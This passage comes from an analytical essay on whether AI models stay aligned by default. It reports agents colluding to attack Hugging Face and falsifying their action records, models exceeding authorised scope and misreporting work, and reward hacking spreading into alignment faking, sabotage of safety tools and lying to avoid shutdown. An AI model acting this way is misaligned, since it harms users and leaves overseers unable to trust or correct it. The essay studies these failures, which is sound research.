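|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures reliable, but their spread shows that the cheating wasn't confined to a few unimportant tasks. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also noted that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats. It did not report asking Sol what users would want or varying the instructions as it had with o3, so the results don't show which explanation applies.

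### Hugging Face

The most serious case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

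Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had quickly found a way to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. They hoped data at Hugging Face would help them get past this check. The agents had inferred the check from the benchmark's published description, but OpenAI had never switched one on.

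The agents' own reasoning indicates that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A failure to represent what people wanted therefore doesn't explain why most of them took part.

In a sense, the agents were acting on someone else's preference, that of a partly imaginary scoring program. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave similarly, by exploiting its reward model's supposed errors, whereas OpenAI had not intended to produce this behaviour.

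A wish for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might produce information for the others. METR found that the agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers". They were therefore acting on the wishes of other agents rather than those of the people who had set the task. This is at least a rough parallel to Sotala's worry that a system with a drive to fulfil preferences might attach itself to the wrong group.

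The impossible tasks are also a reason to consider "outweighed". The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those that could not succeed honestly, which suggests that their instructions had some influence on them while honest success was still possible. Comparing these agents with similar ones given possible tasks would test this. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long records.

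The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and around 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained falsified entries. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He also notes that most of the activity came from an unreleased model built for persistence, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

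### Better on ordinary work, worse under temptation

In the system card for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within what users have authorised. OpenAI's evaluations included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. This is the best recent evidence of ordinary compliance because it draws on work that people wanted done, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

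The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the same two models and got the opposite ranking. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI gave them simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they completed an attack on targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. Sometimes Astra recognised that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have suspected that the situation wasn't real.

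Both results could be right. How often a system oversteps is

(how often it meets a conflict) × (how often it gives way when it does).

Suppose one model faces a conflict between finishing the job and respecting its limits in 1% of ordinary tasks, and oversteps its limits in 6.3% of those conflicts. It then oversteps in 0.063% of all tasks. Suppose a newer model plans better and meets a conflict in only 0.2% of tasks, but oversteps in 29.2% of those conflicts. Its overall rate is 0.058%, so it looks slightly better on ordinary work and much worse in a test made up of conflicts. The conflict frequencies are invented, and hacking exercises differ from office work in other ways, but the example shows why good conduct on tens of thousands of ordinary tasks is weak evidence that a system is guided by its users. Few of those tasks may involve a conflict.

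The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in OpenAI's own tests, and in September 2026 the company dropped its plan to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was also better at finishing complex tasks instead of giving up early.

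That combination suggests the "outweighed" explanation. Users want an agent to finish the job and to stay within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the two. A model that has learned to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle, so it could be satisfying one of the user's preferences while violating the other. This doesn't explain the misleading reports, though, because a user who wants an agent to finish the job has no reason to want a false account of how it did so.

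### What the optimists and the pessimists make of this

The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued for alignment by default in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026, but an optimist can still make a good case. Most of the time, current models understand what people mean and do it. When they go wrong, the reason is usually mundane, such as an impossible task, a scoring program they can see, or an obstacle they have learned to keep trying to get past. None of the cases above required a hidden plan or a dislike of people. Developers can repair broken tasks and scoring programs, and some faults disappear when the user says more precisely what they want.

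The optimist's case is weakest when it comes to the agents' own reasoning. On the hopeful version of premise 3, training ties behaviour to what people want, so recognising that an action is unwanted should tend to stop an agent from taking it. At Hugging Face, recognising this mostly didn't stop the agents. An optimist can reply that this happened under test conditions and largely involved an unreleased model, though Sol, a public model, was also involved.

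Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that alignment remains a hard problem. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned, so he can accept the optimist's account of ordinary use. The pessimist worries about systems whose work people can't check, and about training on longer tasks, where ignoring a limit is rewarded more often. The cheating and the Astra models fit that worry. METR and Redwood needed six days and about $400,000 of computing to get a preliminary view of what a group of agents had done in a week, so raters with only minutes could not score such work reliably.

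*Jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what it has learned to refuse, give a separate reason not to treat refusals as proof of concern for people. If a model refused to explain how to poison someone because it cared whether people die, rewording the request should make no difference, since the victim would still die. If rewording works, the refusal may have depended on how the request looked. But some jailbreaks deceive the model about what is going on, for instance by passing off a real plan as fiction, and a well-meaning chemist could be deceived in the same way. A useful test would be to ask the model, straight after a successful jailbreak, whether its answer is likely to hurt anybody. If it answers no, it was fooled, and the explanation is "not represented". If it answers yes, it represented the harm and helped anyway, like o3 with its plan.

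METR takes some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasons that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts at concealment, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic effort to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, since such training would teach a model to hide its reasoning. But METR says it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

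Whether a fall in cheating would reassure METR depends on how it comes about. If developers fix the faults that allowed cheating to be rewarded, the fall is good news. If they punish the cheating they catch, the model may learn either to stop cheating or to avoid getting caught, and the fall would look the same either way. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

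## Whether the tie holds under further training and stronger optimisation

A model that serves people well when its training ends may later stop doing so. Its developers may optimise harder against the reward model, or train the model for another purpose. Later systems may also keep learning while they work and help build their successors. Premise 4 is that the tie between behaviour and what people want holds through all these changes.

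### Searching harder for a high score

*Best-of-n* selection is one way to search harder without training the policy further. A language model writes n answers to the same request, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With n = 4, this mostly removes bad answers, but with n = 60,000 it may select a strange answer that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a reward model affects the quality of answers. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then selected answers by a small model's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

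They measured the amount of searching by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so *d* is about 0.8 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. The gold score followed the formula

R = d(a − bd),

where *a* sets how fast quality improves at first and *b* sets how fast the reward model's errors catch up. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula gives:

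| d | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = 5. By d = 10 the improvement is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. They fitted the formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(a − b log d).

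For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Random errors alone wouldn't cause the fall. If the score is the true quality plus random noise that varies just as much, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average, but quality still rises. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. One apology may improve a reply to a complaint, but the reply is useless if it contains nothing else.

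In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help much. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Best-of-n also leaves the policy's weights unchanged. If a model that sincerely cared about an old woman wrote her thousands of honest letters and a few flattering ones, a flawed reward model would still pick a flattering one. So overoptimisation can break the connection between her wishes and what she receives even when the model writing the letters has good motives.

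### Overoptimisation in current methods

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

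Developers now often score open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The training reward ended at about 98% in medicine and 95% in science, so anyone who watched only that reward would have missed the declines.

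Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick is always rewarded. Dropping half the criteria reduced the fall in the science score from 21.5 points to 16.4, but barely changed the best scores during training.

More human comparisons should make a reward model harder to exploit, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable improvement that grows roughly as

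√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence, or *d*². Searching further than log M gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Leaving out constants, a divergence of 10 needs about 22,000 comparisons to support it, and a divergence of 20 needs about 485 million. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the best achievable score, although a plain log M did nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the rule with human preferences or with actual training of a policy.

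Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that repeating this reduces overoptimisation, but the benefit levels off after about three rounds. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original model, but this limits how far the policy can improve.

For checkable tasks, developers can look for the loopholes first. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes models that were supposed to fix a bug but instead downloaded a version of the software that already had the fix. Xiaomi used a "hack agent" to search its training tasks for such exploits, and kept repairing the tasks until the agent found no more. This should remove the easy exploits, but a policy that becomes better than the hack agent at finding loopholes may still discover others.

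Most of this research measures only part of the problem. In the experiments by Gao and by Aouad, the gold model both supplied the comparisons and judged the result, so the experiments measured the gap between a reward model and its raters. If the raters would have preferred the swindler to the carer, the gold model would score that preference as correct, and more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't reveal the mistake.

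### When cheating spreads

In these experiments, the damage showed up as worse answers to the kind of request the model was trained on. A study Anthropic published in November 2025 found that learning to cheat at programming could also change how a model behaved elsewhere.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained or told it to deceive. When asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that it should hide this, then gave a plausible but false answer about wanting to help people. When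 the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

Later training on human feedback only partly repaired this. The model behaved well in ordinary chats but remained misaligned in programming work. The researchers had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which meant changing the instructions during training to tell the model that cheating was allowed. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating made the misconduct worse. Anthropic says it already uses inoculation prompting in training Claude.

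On the learned-character account, this happens because training that rewards forbidden cheating may strengthen the character of a cheat, whereas rewarding permitted cheating does not. Suppose a carer's manager pays him by the visit, and he starts signing for visits he never made. If the rules forbid this, he is becoming a person who lies for money, and he may also lie to the old woman he looks after. But if the manager has told everyone that the forms are a formality, a false signature reveals little about his character.

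Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced both the spread and the remedy on a smaller scale. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so correct solutions failed. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs into its code. They then tested it in simulated situations, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system that detects misalignment, and another where it could frame a human trader to get more trading power. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat. But another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from permission,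 so the remedy may depend on the model or the training.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the reassurance in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model seemed convinced, as it spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

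This complicates attempts to secure premise 4 by giving a model the right beliefs before further training. The documents changed what the model said and how it judged cheating, but not how learning to cheat affected the rest of its behaviour. However, when Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, the models adopted those views after learning to cheat. The researchers suspect that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad.

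### Repairs that hide the damage

Some remedies also appear to work because the tests don't resemble the training that caused the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to "I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

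They got a similar result when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 25% when it was asked to format its answers as Python code. When they trained another model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, coding cues could still bring out misalignment.

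Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. The permission that prevented misconduct in general could trigger it later, and so could harmless instructions with a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they probably do in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues' results show that a model can pass the usual tests without being fully repaired, but they used only supervised examples, so it's unclear how much of the weakness remains in a commercial model.

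### Automated repair

A more encouraging result came in August 2026 from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave each team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults in a small open model. The faults included deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

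The scoring made it hard for a method to score well by improving on some tests at the expense of others. Each fault had three to five tests, and a method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, even though its arithmetic mean would be 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

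For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not known about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well in simulated conversations of one to five turns. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results.

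The study shows that faults that developers can measure can often be fixed cheaply. It is weaker evidence that a broken tie can be repaired, because the target models had ordinary faults and hadn't first learned to cheat, as Anthropic's model had. A closer test would have the agents repair a model whose cheating had spread, then check for misconduct in programming tasks as well as in conversation. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so the result depends on having several good tests for each fault.

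Repair is also a form of optimisation against a proxy. A Redwood Research post co-written by Westover and Khandelwal compares alignment to a warm pot on a burner that can run out of gas. It suggests that if developers select too hard against a fixed set of alignment measures, models may drift in ways those measures don't detect. The unseen test in the August study guards against this only until developers start using it to choose methods. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.

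### Learning what a goal means

In his 2023 essay *The alignment stability problem*, Seth Herd worries that an AI system's alignment could change without anyone training it to. He notes that the neural networks of the time stopped learning once people began to use them, but he expects developers to build agents that keep learning, because such agents will be more useful. Their alignment could then shift even if they never decide to change their goals.

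One reason is that learning can change what a goal means to the system. Herd refers to a thought experiment about a system whose only goal is to make diamonds. As it learns more physics, its idea of what counts as a diamond may change, and its behaviour with it. Similarly, an AI system that looks after the old woman might value her independence, and at first take this to mean living in her own house. After dealing with thousands of other people, it might conclude that independence means making her own choices, or needing nobody. The first conclusion seems like better understanding. The second might lead it to discourage her daughter's visits, yet both would look like learning to the system.

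A system that reflects on its several goals may also find that they conflict, as the old woman's safety and independence often do. If it can modify itself, it might resolve the conflict by giving up one of the goals. Herd thinks many goals could collapse into one this way. People mostly don't do this, but their intelligence and ability to alter themselves are limited.

People are also Herd's main reason for hope. Someone who loses their religion usually still wants to help others, and changes only their view of how to do it. But this stability has lasted only for a human lifetime, and continuing rewards, such as the pleasure of making others happy, may have helped to maintain it. It is also incomplete. Herd mentions a friend who divorced after treatment for sleep apnoea. The friend explained that he and his wife had both been sad and angry when they married, and that he no longer was.

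Drift matters more when something pushes it in one direction. A hundred shifts of one unit in random directions typically leave a system about 10 units from where it began, while a hundred in the same direction leave it 100 units away. Reinforcement learning would push a system in one direction if it repeatedly rewarded finishing a task at somebody's expense.

### Would a system protect its own values?

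The contrary view is that a capable system would prevent this drift because it judges plans by its current values, as Byrnes argued about a system that valued the moon. If it wants the old woman to be happy and free, it would rate poorly any plan that made it indifferent to her, since she would then lose its help. Herd accepts the general argument, at least for systems that choose actions by their consequences. He also cites Alex Turner's argument that a system would act on its dominant values to keep training from strengthening competing ones. But he thinks this protects best against sudden changes to a system's most central value, and the system might never recognise a slow change in what "free" means as a threat.

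The argument also applies to bad or mistaken values, as it did to the system that took a paper circle for the moon. Anthropic's cheating model lied about its aims because it reasoned that honesty would lead to its shutdown.

The contrary view is stronger for a system with the drive Sotala describes, because it wants people to get what they want and so has a reason to welcome correction. One of Herd's readers went further and considered the problem practically solved by systems that keep learning what people value. Herd replied that such a system still has to interpret its central goal of learning and serving human values, and that its interpretation could change.

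By 2024, Herd had come to favour systems that follow instructions over systems that act on human values directly. People could then watch for changes and order corrections. He thinks this would solve the stability problem but create another severe one, because rival humans would control systems capable of improving themselves. The approach also depends on the system continuing to understand and obey orders to accept correction.

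### Aligning the next system

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers the same problem across generations of AI and sees two ways to keep systems aligned as they become more powerful. Researchers could find a method reliable enough to use on every later system, or they could align one system of roughly human ability and have it work out how to align the next. Ordinary training is unlikely to be that reliable, so alignment by default depends on the second approach. He finds this frightening because people would have to trust the first system without a sure way to tell whether it was aligned, and finding such a test would already be most of the solution to alignment.

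AI systems have begun to do some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that leading models now help develop their successors. The agents in the August study developed alignment methods themselves, but on problems where a test could show whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues chose such problems partly because an automated researcher is more dangerous where people would misjudge its work and miss its errors. Wentworth's problem is the more dangerous kind, because no test can yet establish that a successor cares about people.

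He expects the outcome to depend on what the first system is really pursuing. A system that tries to look helpful will design a successor that is better at looking helpful, and its faults will grow. A system that has a basically correct model of human values and acts on it would design its successor to do the same. It could still make honest mistakes, but would have no reason to hide them and would try to find and fix them.

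Suppose each generation adds one unit of new error and passes on k times the error it inherited. If each generation repairs half of what it inherits (k = 0.5), the total never exceeds 2 units. After ten generations, the total reaches 10 units if they repair nothing (k = 1) and about 26 if each makes inherited errors 20% worse (k = 1.2). Wentworth hopes that a system aligned by default would keep k below 1. To check this, developers would have to measure the errors in each generation, including those that a deceptive system would try to hide.
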